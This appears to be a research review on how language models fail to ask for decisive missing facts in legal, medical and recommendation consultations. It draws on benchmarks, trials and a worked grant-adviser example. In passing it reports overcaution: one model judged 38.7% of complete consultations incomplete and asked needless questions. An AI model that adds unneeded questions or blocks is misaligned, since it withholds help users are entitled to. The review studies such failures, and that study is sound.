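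*Thomson* (2026), a paper on further training of existing models, describes a legal test of the same kind, in which each question leaves out one to six elements. One question is about a goat that has injured two farmhands, but it doesn't mention who owns the goat or which state's law applies. A farmhand would hardly think to include either, because he knows whose goat it is and what state he lives in. People can leave out a decisive fact because it is too obvious to them, as well as because they don't realise it matters.

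### Consultations in which every hidden fact matters

*PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on Chinese legal work. One part consists of 60 consultations adapted from real cases, in which clients ramble, misuse legal terms and leave things out. For instance, a client may say that he was "defrauded" when the law would call the offence illegal fundraising. Each of the roughly 550 items in the marking scheme is tied to an indispensable fact that the client has not stated, that the model must ask about, and that affects how the law classifies the case or who owes what to whom. Routine facts earn no marks, so a model can't use them to make up for missing a decisive one.

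The models did better than the medical examples might suggest. GPT-5.2 earned 79.6% of the available marks and GPT-5 78.7%. The median across the 24 models was about 63%, and Ernie 5.0 scored lowest, at 27.8%.

Those scores come from a judge model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, whose marks for consultations correlated at 0.86 with those of human legal experts. Marks from GPT-5.1, another candidate judge, correlated at only 0.47 on the same task.

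The benchmark also includes case analysis, where the model receives the facts in writing and is scored partly on how well it sets them out. All 24 models did better on that score than on the consultations. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 83.6% for setting out the facts and 68.9% on the consultations, while GPT-4o scored 67.9% and 47.9%. The cases and marking schemes differ, so the size of the gap means little, but its direction is consistent with handling a fact being easier than realising that it is missing. Shi and colleagues read the low-scoring consultations and found fluent replies that gave advice without first confirming key facts.

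Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the questions themselves more strictly in *LexPilot*. They took 432 Chinese civil judgments and had legal experts check which facts bore on the point the court treated as decisive. For each case, they produced two versions of a client's conversation with a lawyer, one with those facts and one without. The experts confirmed that the incomplete version no longer supported a definite conclusion. This is close to a flip test, with a real court's reasoning used to identify which facts matter.

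In a preliminary study, GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5 responded to consultations that lacked a decisive fact. Only 4% to 7% of their responses explicitly called the information inadequate, while 34% to 41% simply predicted the verdict.

In the main experiment, the researchers required the models to ask a question, so uncertainty about whether questions were allowed can't explain the failures. A model passed a consultation if at least one question in two rounds was relevant to the disputed point and answerable from the facts of the case. Claude Opus 5 did best of the ten models, failing in 25.8% of consultations. LawLLM-7B, which had special legal training, did worst, failing in 60.8%.

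Even an acceptable question may not elicit the fact. The legal experts wrote sample questions to check the simulated client, and about 7% of the acceptable ones received a reply that was insufficient, inaccurate or too revealing.

When the models could choose whether to ask, they also asked unnecessary questions. Claude Opus 5 correctly identified 83.6% of the incomplete consultations, but it also judged 38.7% of the complete ones to be incomplete. Even with this tendency to ask too often, it couldn't reliably find the right question.

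Zhang and colleagues then measured how much the right question helped three models predict the court's ruling on each claim (supported, partly supported or dismissed). They compared the predictions with the real rulings using quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Mistaking "supported" for "dismissed" counts four times as much as being off by one category.

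| What the model had to go on | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete consultation, no questions | 0.431 | 0.428 | 0.357 |
| After questions that missed the decisive facts | 0.386 | 0.373 | 0.303 |
| After questions that brought them out | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.488 |
| Complete consultation | 0.646 | 0.623 | 0.592 |

Questions that brought out the decisive facts closed more than half of the gap between the no-question score and the score with the complete consultation. When the questions missed those facts, each model scored 0.045 to 0.055 lower than if it had asked nothing, a drop roughly two to three times the variation in no-question scores between repeated runs. The researchers don't establish the cause. Perhaps the extra conversation made the models more confident or drew their attention to something irrelevant.

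The difficulty also varies among decisive facts, so a fact isn't hard to find just because it's decisive. On average, the three models in the table asked good questions most often when the dispute was about who was liable or who held a right, and least often when it was about an amount of money. The researchers suggest that a gap in liability is easy to see, while a sum may depend on scattered figures, any of which could be missing.

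### The nearest thing to a comparison within a case

*LexPilot* can't compare decisive facts with routine ones, because its incomplete consultations leave out only facts related to the disputed point. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to making this comparison. Each of its 461 Chinese and US cases has about twelve annotated facts of varying importance, and legal experts also listed the follow-up and verification questions a lawyer should ask. The model interviews a simulated client for up to ten turns and then writes a legal memo.

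GPT-5.5 covered 83.7% of the facts but asked only 57.6% of the questions on the experts' list. GLM-5.1 covered 76.6% of the facts and asked 36.0% of the questions. All 26 models had the same kind of gap. The gap alone does not show that models pick up the easy facts and miss the crucial ones.

But the two scores measure different things. A talkative client can supply a fact without being asked, which raises coverage but not the other score. Some of the listed questions check a fact the client has already given, for example by asking whether there is a document to prove it. A model that skipped such a question would have the fact but would not have verified it. To compare decisive facts with routine ones, someone would have to label the twelve facts in each case and calculate a rate for each group.

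*QuestBench* directly tests whether models can choose the right question to ask, though only in puzzles. Each puzzle lacks exactly one piece of information, and the model must pick from several options the question that would supply it. Models did well on grade-school mathematics but chose correctly only 40–50% of the time in logic and planning.

That is a poor result, but it doesn't show that models avoid the decisive question. Suppose a model picks it 45% of the time from a list of three. The other two questions then average 27.5% each, so the model still picks the decisive question more often than the others on average. With a longer list, the lead would be greater. On this evidence, models favor the decisive question, but not strongly enough to be reliable. An interview is harder, because the model has to think of the question before it can choose it.

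### Reasons to doubt the claim

Test authors who want a difficult benchmark have good reason to build it around facts that models miss. The benchmark will then make decisive facts seem harder to find than they generally are.

Suppose the grant adviser misses every kind of fact 30% of the time, purely by chance. A tester tries it on 100 disqualifying facts and builds a benchmark from the 30 it misses. In the tester's records, the adviser finds 0% of disqualifying facts and 70% of routine ones, although it is equally likely to miss either kind. If the tester ran the same 30 cases again, the adviser would find about 70% of the disqualifying facts. Real models tend to repeat their mistakes, so they would find fewer on a second run, but some of the apparent difference would still disappear.

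The vomiting study has a milder selection problem. Hua and colleagues wrote their scripts so that the opening message would invite harmless-sounding advice, and they included no patients who actually had food poisoning. This design can fairly demonstrate a danger but is poorly suited to measuring how common it is.

The objection is weaker against *LexPilot*, which took its facts from court judgments without regard to which ones models missed. But *LexPilot* kept only judgments that explicitly stated a point of dispute. A decisive fact that both sides accept, such as the date of a contract, is therefore unlikely to be in the test, and it may be easy for models to find.

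Test authors can also remove checks that models already make. To focus on the legal questions that varied between cases, *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), a study of unemployment insurance claims, tells models in one set-up to assume that claimants are able and available to work and earned enough to qualify, unless the file says otherwise. But a claimant who isn't able to work can lose the benefit, so these routine checks can uncover disqualifying facts. A model that would have made them gets no credit, and its score depends on the less standard facts that remain.

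Some of the medical results suggest that the decisive facts are not the ones found least often. Kimi-K2.5 made the most accurate diagnoses in Mohamed and colleagues' benchmark, even though it obtained few of the available facts. It probably would not have come first if the facts it missed had mostly been the decisive ones, although having the examination findings from the start must have helped. Prescribing may be different, as the omitted allergies and past illnesses suggest.

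Decisive facts are usually rarer than routine ones, and users also seem less likely to volunteer them. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) raises this concern about people who go to court without a lawyer and may not know which facts to mention.

*LexPilot* includes a small experiment on the same point. Sixteen undergraduates, half of them law students, read 50 real cases each, with two minutes per case, and then wrote to a legal assistant from memory as if they were the plaintiff. The law students included 86.6% of the key details and the others 68.1%. The two groups' messages were almost equally long, so the students without legal training must have included more material of other kinds. That material was probably routine, but Zhang and colleagues counted only the key details, so this isn't certain.

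This alone could make a model look as though it neglects decisive facts. Suppose the joinery's owner volunteers each routine fact half the time and never mentions the earlier grant. The adviser asks about 40% of whatever the owner has left out, without regard to its importance. With these invented figures, the elicitation rates are

routine facts: 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.4) = 70%

earlier grant: 0 + (1 × 0.4) = 40%.

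The decisive fact comes out 30 points less often, even though the adviser's questions aren't biased against it. A tester who recorded only which facts came out would conclude that the adviser is worst at finding what matters. If the tester also recorded which facts the owner had volunteered, they would see that the adviser asks about everything equally, when it should ask about earlier grants first.

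## Why does a model that asks many good questions leave out the one that matters?

Many real models would do better if they asked about every topic equally. In AIPatient Arena, they asked repeatedly about the patient's complaint but in most consultations didn't ask about past illnesses.

Four explanations seem plausible. Disqualifying facts are rare, so a question about one usually gets an uninteresting "no". The model may assume that "no" without recognising it as an assumption. The user may have described the problem in a way that makes the question seem irrelevant. Or training may have taught the model to answer immediately. All four could be true of the same model, but they predict different behaviour, and some have much better evidence than others.

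### Rare facts carry little information

Suppose, again with invented figures, that one in twenty of the firms that consult the grant adviser has already had the grant. One way to rate a question is by how much uncertainty the answer removes. Information theory measures uncertainty as *entropy*, in units called bits. For a fact that is true with probability p and false otherwise,

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

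If the machine is equally likely to arrive before or after the end of the tax year, p is 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit. For the earlier grant, p is 0.05 and

entropy = (0.05 × 4.32) + (0.95 × 0.074) = 0.29 bits.

An honest answer removes all uncertainty about the fact, so these numbers are also the *expected information gain* of the two questions. An adviser that always chose the question with the highest information gain would ask about delivery first. If all nine routine facts had even odds, it would ask nine reasonable-looking questions about them before asking about the earlier grant, so with a limit of nine turns it would never ask about the grant.

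The other way to rate a question is by how much the answer would improve the decision. Suppose a barred firm wastes £1,000 of work if it applies, and a wrong delivery date on the form costs £20 to correct. If the adviser doesn't ask about earlier grants, its best advice is to apply, since nineteen firms in twenty are eligible and the grant is worth having. That advice loses £1,000 in one case in twenty, or £50 on average. Asking avoids the loss, so the question is worth £50. If the adviser guesses the delivery date, it will be wrong half the time, so asking for the date is worth £10. Decision theorists call these amounts the *expected value of information*.

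| Invented figures | Chance that a guess is wrong | Cost of a wrong guess | Information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier grant | 5% | £1,000 | 0.29 bits | £50 |
| Delivery date | 50% | £20 | 1 bit | £10 |

The two rules rank the questions in opposite orders, and would still do so unless the figures changed a lot. If only one firm in a hundred were barred, asking about the earlier grant would yield 0.08 bits, about a twelfth of what asking about the delivery date yields, but each question would be worth £10.

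Questions also cost something, if only the owner's time and patience. The adviser should ask when

probability of the fact × loss if the adviser misses it > cost of asking.

If each question costs £2, the adviser should ask about earlier grants as long as more than one firm in 500 has had one. It should ask about the delivery date only if a guess would be wrong more than one time in ten. This rule assumes that the adviser would otherwise say "apply". If most firms were barred, "don't apply" would be the better guess, and the benefit of asking would come from finding the eligible firms.

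The regret that Tang and colleagues calculate doesn't account for probability. The earlier grant has a regret of 1 whether it affects one firm in twenty or one in a million, so the adviser can't use regret alone to judge when a danger is too remote to ask about.

Several recent papers apply the same reasoning to language models. In *Value of Information* (2026), the model estimates how good its decision would be after each possible answer, then subtracts the value of acting now and a penalty for asking. It asks the best question only if the result is positive. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people do something similar, and ask when their best available action risks turning out much worse than what they could do with full information.

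*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) shows that the value of a question becomes its information gain if questions are free and the reward is for being certain instead of for doing the task well. Information gain is therefore the right rule for someone who only wants to know things, but the joinery's owner wants to avoid wasting £1,000.

Developers still use information gain. *CLAIM* (2026), for example, uses it to choose clarifying questions for training data. Several models answer a request, and a program groups their answers by meaning and measures the entropy across the groups. The models answer again after a simulated user replies to each candidate question, and the program keeps the question that lowers the entropy most.

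Measuring uncertainty about the *answer* avoids part of the problem, because a question about the delivery date would get no credit if the date wouldn't change the advice. But if every model says "apply" because none of them has considered the three-year bar, the entropy is already zero and no question can lower it. The method also doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do.

None of this shows that an ordinary chatbot chooses its questions by information gain, and some evidence suggests that it doesn't. When a patient typed "chest hurt", the models that Hua and colleagues tested asked about emergency warning signs, even though strained muscles are far more common than collapsed lungs.

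A tester could check whether rarity matters by telling the grant adviser that half of all applicants have had the grant before. If the adviser still doesn't ask whether this applicant has had it, rarity isn't the reason. The tester could also lower the cost of a wasted application from £1,000 to £20 to see whether the adviser responds to the stakes at all.

### The model fills in the answer itself

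When an adviser model reads that a joinery wants a machine, it may assume there was no earlier grant without ever considering the question, so it doesn't ask.

Some evidence for this habit comes from *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compared GPT-4o with clinicians at interviewing simulated patients. Six clinicians did one interview each, lasting about 20 minutes, and GPT-4o did ten, averaging the same number of messages. Each patient had ten yes-or-no facts to find, such as whether they had a job, drank alcohol or had a family history of mental illness. A form completed after each interview recorded an answer for each fact, and one option was "unclear/not addressed".

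GPT-4o looked like the better interviewer, bringing out 22 of the 25 facts that were true of its patients (88%), while the clinicians brought out 7 of 18 (39%). But the clinicians were working faster than usual, since a real intake at their hospital routinely takes more than an hour.

But the forms for GPT-4o's interviews also contained definite answers on topics nobody had raised. This happened in 21 of 37 cases (56.8%), compared with 5 of 18 (27.8%) for the clinicians. Per interview, it happened 2.5 times as often with GPT-4o. All of these answers were "no", and about 95% of GPT-4o's were right.

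That accuracy explains why the habit usually works and why it's dangerous. If one in twenty firms has had the grant, an adviser that always assumes "no earlier grant" is right about 95% of firms but wrong about every firm that the rule excludes. Someone checking a random sample of its assumptions would find few errors.

Interviewers also seem less likely to assume that a patient doesn't have a condition when the condition is common. A family history of mental illness is fairly common, and neither GPT-4o nor the clinicians ever assumed that a patient had none. This is better evidence for the rarity explanation than any calculation, but it could also be that interviewers nearly always ask about family history and so seldom have to assume an answer.

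The comparison with clinicians is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4o may have made some of the five assumptions attributed to them. GPT-4o filled in the forms for its own interviews from the transcripts, and Shi and colleagues say they compared transcripts on both sides for consistency. They also had GPT-4o fill in forms from the clinicians' transcripts, and those forms matched the clinicians' own on 87.1% of items. The difference could partly reflect what each set of transcripts left unresolved, and with so few interviews it could easily shrink in a larger study.

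A model can miss a fact by accepting a vague reply, just as it can by never asking. Each simulated patient had a safety concern, such as a risk of self-harm. GPT-4o identified it in nine of ten interviews and the clinicians in three of six. But GPT-4o got the detail a clinician would need in only three of its nine, compared with two of the clinicians' three. In six interviews, the patient disclosed something and GPT-4o changed the subject without acknowledging it. When GPT-4o asked one patient about thoughts of self-harm, the patient said "not really" and then mentioned getting tired of everything sometimes. GPT-4o next asked about concentration. A clinician who got a similar reply stayed on the subject for six turns.

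A tester who only recorded which subjects came up would give GPT-4o full marks for that question about self-harm. The grant adviser could fail in the same way by asking about earlier funding, hearing "nothing much", and moving on to the supplier.

Sometimes the assumption is visible in the model's output. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes models in training that wrote a clarifying question and then supplied their own plausible answer in the same message. This was one of the two main ways their questions failed. The other was restating the request without asking anything.

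*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* cites a 2025 experiment by Yang and colleagues in which models received requests that left out a fact. In 41.1% of cases, the models assumed a value without saying so and answered.

To test this explanation on the grant adviser, you could ask it after each interview to list what it had assumed. If it wrote "no grant in the last three years", it had the rule in mind and assumed the applicant met it. If it didn't list this, you would need to check whether it knew the rule. The adviser might have made up the list afterwards, so the test would be more convincing if it also wrote out its reasoning during the interview.

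### The user has already named the problem

Doctors choose many of their questions by keeping several explanations in mind. A model that has settled on food poisoning can ask good questions about what the patient ate and never consider diabetes.

Models are poor at producing a *differential diagnosis*, the list of possible explanations, according to *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026). The study tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 cases from a medical manual. The models received more information at each stage of a case as they picked out the possible diagnoses, chose tests, named the final diagnosis and planned the treatment.

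The models often failed more than 80% of the questions about possible diagnoses. They did best on the final diagnosis. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study, reports that all of them got it right more than 90% of the time once they had the relevant information. Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely" onto single answers, while clinicians keep their uncertainty open and refine it.

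That could well be true, but the experiment doesn't show it. A model passed a question only if it named every correct option and no incorrect one. A model that listed too many possibilities therefore failed too, and that is the opposite of committing early. The rule is also very strict. If a question had ten options and a model judged each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it would get the whole question right only

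0.85¹⁰ = 20%

of the time, for a failure rate of 80%. On the study's other measure, average accuracy, the gap looks much smaller. The regression puts questions about possible diagnoses about 21 percentage points below those about the final diagnosis.

The case also supplied each new fact without the models having to ask, so the study doesn't show whether a short list of possible diagnoses leads to missing questions. The study ran the models with optional reasoning settings switched off and had no clinicians for comparison. It would help to know which diagnoses the models left out. If they were mostly the rare and dangerous ones, the connection with disqualifying facts would be much closer.

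*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct examples. When asked "How should I treat pregnancy sciatica?", GPT-4o explained how to relieve sciatica. The reviewing physician pointed out that GPT-4o had assumed the patient's own diagnosis was correct, and that back pain in pregnancy can be a sign of early labour. When asked what to do if a child swallows a penny, GPT-4o did not check that the object was a penny, although a button battery would need emergency removal.

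In both cases, the user's wording hides the question that matters. The owner of the joinery could also hide it by writing, "We qualify for the machinery grant. Should we apply this month or next?" An adviser that accepts the first sentence will ask sensible questions about timing, cash flow and delivery dates, but not whether the joinery qualifies.

These examples are persuasive, but the physicians chose them to illustrate a problem, so they can't show how common it is. Changing only the wording would better test whether it causes the omission. If a model asks about contractions when the patient writes "back pain in pregnancy" but not when she writes "pregnancy sciatica", the wording caused the omission. If it fails to ask either way, something else did. The only comparison of this kind so far is the pair of heart failure patients that Mohamed and colleagues describe. The vomiting and sore-leg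 scripts also open with the patient's own guess, but neither has a version that leaves the guess out.

### Training rewards an immediate answer

The pregnancy and penny questions come from a set of 222 that Draelos and colleagues asked four chatbots in late 2024. Most were short, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" Physicians judged each reply without knowing which chatbot had written it. They rated 21.6% of Claude's replies problematic, 27.5% of Gemini's, 31.5% of GPT-4o's and 43.2% of Llama's. The share they considered unsafe ranged from 5% for Claude to 13.5% for GPT-4o.

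The chatbots' most common fault was failing to ask a question about the patient. They almost always answered straight away, so the physicians recorded this fault only when it made the reply problematic.

Some of the missing facts were disqualifying. When asked how to lower blood pressure quickly, Gemini recommended potassium-rich foods, which can be dangerous for someone with chronic kidney disease. GPT-4o answered a question about a constipated child by suggesting water or diluted juice for a baby, but babies under six months shouldn't have water. None of the four chatbots gave an acceptable reply to a question about bleeding in pregnancy, where the right advice depends on how far along the pregnancy is.

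The chatbots could sometimes have added a caveat instead of asking a question. For potassium, "unless you have kidney disease" would have been enough. The study is limited because only one physician judged each reply, the questions came from search-engine suggestions, and the models are now about two years old.

The evidence about why chatbots answer at once comes from research on abstention. A model *abstains* when it withholds a definite answer, whether by saying that information is missing, expressing doubt or asking for clarification. A model can abstain without asking the right question, but one that never abstains will never ask it.

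Training could discourage a model from pointing out that a fact is missing. *Reasoning models* learn to write out their working before they answer, and developers often train them on problems with answers that a program can check. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0. A wild guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "you haven't told me the price" always scores 0. If all the training problems are complete, there are also no cases where abstaining would be correct.

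*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found the pattern that this would produce. The benchmark has more than 35,000 questions, drawn from 20 datasets, that a model shouldn't answer definitively. The paper compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, even in mathematics and science.

They also tested one family of models, Tülu 3, after each stage of its training. When a question lacked necessary details, the model abstained much less often after the stage where it learned to imitate example answers. They suggest that the examples included few incomplete questions. The last stage, which rewarded checkable answers, lowered abstention again. Because these comparisons follow the same model through training, they are better evidence about the cause than comparing different companies' chatbots.

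The models did especially badly on MediQ, a set of medical questions, where they almost never abstained when they should have. The program that judged the replies agreed with human labels only 88% of the time, but that many errors can't explain a result so close to zero.

Newer models show a similar effect. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasoning and ordinary versions of six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The gap between answering well and abstaining well was larger in the reasoning versions, even though the instructions warned that information might be missing. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tests whether models abstain from unsuitable robot instructions, GPT-5.4 abstained less with more reasoning effort. Model size made little difference.

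Tsvilodub and colleagues also found that all the reasoning models abstained less reliably than people. The people had an easier task, though, because they saw examples beforehand and chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while the models had to raise the problem in their own words.

#### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A model that answers an incomplete question may have missed the gap, or noticed it and answered anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguished these cases in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* by reading the models' written reasoning. Their figures for two models work out as follows.

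| Out of 100 incomplete questions | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't notice the gap | 54.7 | 47.1 |
| Noticed it but answered anyway | 26.7 | 31.8 |
| Abstained | 18.6 | 21.1 |

When these models noticed that something was missing, they still gave an answer about 60% of the time, so their assumptions were not always silent. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models recognize that a problem has no solution but fail to say so. The models that Tsvilodub and colleagues examined mentioned the gap within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning, and the rest was mostly wasted.

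A missing disqualifying fact is probably harder to notice than these gaps. Many of the test questions are sums with a number removed, so the model finds the gap as soon as it tries to do the sum. But the grant adviser can write complete and sensible advice without considering earlier grants.

Gu and colleagues then changed the reward. The models earned a point for abstaining on an incomplete question or answering a complete one correctly, and lost a point for abstaining on a complete one. Abstention on incomplete questions rose from 18.6% to 52.7% for the DeepSeek model and from 21.1% to 63.6% for Qwen, while accuracy on complete questions fell by less than two percentage points. Another version required the models to decide whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it. This raised abstention on incomplete questions to 88.5% and 72.4%, but the models also declined to answer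 more of the complete questions.

This is good evidence that rewards control how readily a model abstains, but it doesn't prove that the original training removed the ability. An instruction to check for missing information before answering raised abstention to 52.7% and 65.8%, about as much as the simpler retraining did. Zhang and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from VagueBench.

#### Whether to ask, and what to ask

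Training that favours quick answers should reduce questions of every kind, so it can't explain why a model asks fifteen questions but none about allergies. In both AIPatient Arena and *LexPilot*, the models had to ask questions and still often left out the ones that mattered.

Reasoning training may help models choose what to ask. In the staged medical cases, the reasoning-optimised models had an average combined score of 0.76, compared with 0.67 for the others. They may be better at working through a case and so think of more possibilities to ask about, even if they are less willing to stop and ask.

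The training experiments in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* also suggest that deciding when to ask and choosing what to ask are separate skills. The method gives one reward for deciding to ask when a request is ambiguous, and another, based on information gain, for asking something useful. Without the first reward, the model asked about far fewer ambiguous requests. It was still about as good at deciding when to ask if only the second was removed, but its answers after asking were worse. A developer could therefore train the grant adviser not to answer too soon, and it could still ask about the delivery date.

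## How much depends on what the other person volunteers?

The grant adviser's elicitation rate depends on what the joinery's owner says as well as on what the adviser asks. Any adviser will look thorough if the owner mentions the earlier grant in the opening message, but even the right question won't uncover it if the owner denies having received it.

### Why people leave out disqualifying facts

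People often leave out a disqualifying fact because they don't know it matters. Someone who takes St John's wort for low mood may not think of it as a medicine, although it can make the contraceptive pill less effective.

Others would disclose the fact if someone asked. *Disclosure of complementary medicine use to medical providers*, a systematic review, found 25 studies of why patients hadn't told their doctors about using complementary medicine. The most common reason was fear of disapproval, followed by the doctor not asking and the belief that telling the doctor wasn't important. Only four studies reported why patients did tell their doctors, and the most common reason was that the doctor had asked.

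People also keep quiet because disclosure would hurt them. Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, surveyed 4,510 US adults in two online samples, one limited to people aged 50 and over. In the older sample, 61% had at some point avoided telling a clinician at least one of seven things, such as a poor diet or a missed prescription, compared with 81% in the other sample. Between 10% and 16% had deliberately not mentioned a medicine they took.

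People most often left something out because they didn't want to be judged or lectured, a reason given for 64% of the omissions in the older sample and 82% in the other. "I didn't think it mattered" was given for 33% and 39%. The survey probably understates how often ignorance was the cause, because people can't report avoiding a subject that never occurred to them.

More serious facts aren't necessarily easier to disclose. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* covers abuse, sexual assault, depression and suicidal thoughts. Of the people who had experienced at least one of these, 40% in one sample and 47.5% in another had withheld at least one from their clinician, most often because they were embarrassed.

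A patient who hides an allergy suffers for it, but the joinery's owner might receive the money by hiding the earlier grant. A precise question works well if the owner doesn't know about the three-year rule, but an owner who does know may answer falsely. Drawing out concealed facts takes other skills, which some researchers now try to train.

### Changing only the disclosure rule

A tester can measure how much the user affects the result by keeping the facts the same and changing only the point at which the user reveals them. *τ-Rec-Books* (Narasimhan and Narasimhan, 2026) did this with models that recommend a book from a catalogue of 20,000.

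In one of their tasks, a reader wants a science fiction book for young adults, published no later than 2001. The *volunteer* version states all of this at the start. The *mixed* version mentions only science fiction and gives the rest when the model asks about genre and date. The *hidden* version also gives the date when asked, but never reveals that the book must be for young adults. If the model asks about genre, this reader would "rather not say more". The model can then only propose a book, which the reader accepts or rejects without giving a reason.

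The benchmark contains 150 such requests, each in all three versions. A program with fixed rules simulates the reader, and another checks the recommended book against the catalogue, so in the main experiment no language model affects what the reader discloses or how the recommendation is scored. Each requirement rules out some books that meet all the others, so ignoring any one of them can lead to an unsuitable recommendation.

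Four models attempted 51 of the requests in every version, at least four times each and with two search tools. These are their average results on the 45 requests that at least one book could satisfy.

| | Volunteer | Mixed | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a single attempt | 97.5% | 75.6% | 28.3% |
| Success on all four of four attempts | 95.5% | 58.2% | 9.9% |

If every attempt at a mixed request had the same independent 75.6% chance of success, all four attempts would succeed 33% of the time (0.756⁴). The actual figure is 58.2%, so the failures must be concentrated in particular requests and models.

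GPT-6.1 Sol is the clearest case. It succeeded on at least 99% of the volunteer requests but only 42% to 46% of the mixed ones, the worst result of the four. It elicited none of the facts it had to ask for in 40% to 49% of its mixed attempts, depending on the search tool. It elicited all of them in 101 attempts, fewer than one in five, and all 101 succeeded.

A further experiment suggests that asking made the difference, though those 101 attempts might also have been at easier requests. On 18 of the requests, the researchers also told the models that the user might have unstated requirements and that they should ask about them first. GPT-6.1 Sol's success on mixed requests rose by 59 points, and every model reached at least 93.1%. The original instructions had already told the models to find out the user's preferences and warned that a book missing any requirement would count as a failure.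 As in VagueBench, the models could ask but often didn't unless told to more directly.

The mixed version tests whether a model asks, but not whether it thinks of the right question, because the model can get all the information by asking one question that names every field in the catalogue. A grant adviser has no such list, so a similar instruction would probably help it less.

#### Proposing an answer first

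On the hidden requests, models usually failed by committing to a book they had never proposed to the reader. This happened in 78% of all failed attempts and in 415 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 416 failures. Most of these recommendations came after the reader had declined to answer a question, which should have been a warning.

The researchers then told the models to propose each book and wait for a verdict before recommending it. On the same 18 requests, success on the hidden version rose to between 48% and 62%, depending on the model. That is a large improvement, but a simple script did about as well, at 60%. The script asks one question about every field, then proposes the most popular matching books until the reader accepts one.

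Success rose to between 71% and 83% when the researchers also explained that a refusal to answer meant there was a hidden requirement and that a rejected book failed at least one requirement. A more systematic script solved every request by listing the possible hidden requirements and crossing off any that a rejected book met. The models therefore needed both to understand the reader's replies better and to use them better.

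The main experiment also included six requests that no book could satisfy, so the right response was to recommend nothing. These most resemble the case of the joinery, which shouldn't apply at all. The models always got this right when the reader stated everything and the search tool could filter by each field, but they got it right 4.7% of the time when the reader hid a requirement. Telling the models to propose books first hardly helped, because a few rejections can't prove that every other book is unsuitable.

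Proposing an answer works only if the user can recognise a wrong one. The reader knows at once that a book is for adults, but an owner who has never heard of the three-year rule will accept "you should apply". The adviser would also have to state the condition, as in "you can apply, provided you haven't had this grant in the last three years". Some people do need such a prompt. In 11,348 conversations in which people recommended films to each other, users stated 36% of their first requirements for genre, era or origin unprompted, 52% in answer to a question, and 12% only after a suggestion.

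### Real people with a chatbot

The rules in τ-Rec-Books are precise, but Narasimhan and Narasimhan haven't compared them with how people behave. The largest source of evidence from people is a randomised trial in *Nature Medicine*, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Each participant played the patient, named possible conditions, and decided what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used their usual methods, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

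When given the full scenarios, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who consulted the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group.

Missing facts can explain less than half of that drop, because most of it happened after a model had already named a relevant condition. The models named one in about 69% of their conversations with participants, 26 points less than with the full scenario. The rate fell by at least another 34 points in the final answers, often because participants didn't pick out the right suggestion from several.

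The researchers also read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant added more symptoms later. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a reprint of a New York Times article, describes a conversation in which a participant mentioned severe stomach pains but not their location or frequency. The model suggested indigestion, but the correct answer was gallstones.

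These participants had all the facts in writing and no reason to be embarrassed about an invented patient's symptoms. Their omissions therefore fit the explanation in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (University of Oxford, 2026) that participants often didn't know what information the models needed. One participant, however, deliberately withheld information to test the model's suggestions against it later. Real patients might leave out more because they are ashamed, or less because they feel the symptoms themselves.

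Newer models have replaced all three models in the trial. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company had phased out the model in the study and that its current models were significantly better at health questions. The spokesperson also said current ChatGPT models were roughly six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Meta didn't respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

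OpenAI's figures are internal. A sixfold increase could be from 2% to 12% or from 15% to 90%, and it doesn't show whether the questions bring out the facts that matter. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether the people who use them will too.

### Can a simulated user stand in for a person?

Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with language models playing the participants. The simulated participants identified relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants. They also struggled with different scenarios than the real participants did, so a tester couldn't have used them to predict where people would have trouble. But the simulated participants also wrote the final answers and may have drawn on their own medical knowledge, so their higher score doesn't prove that they disclosed more.

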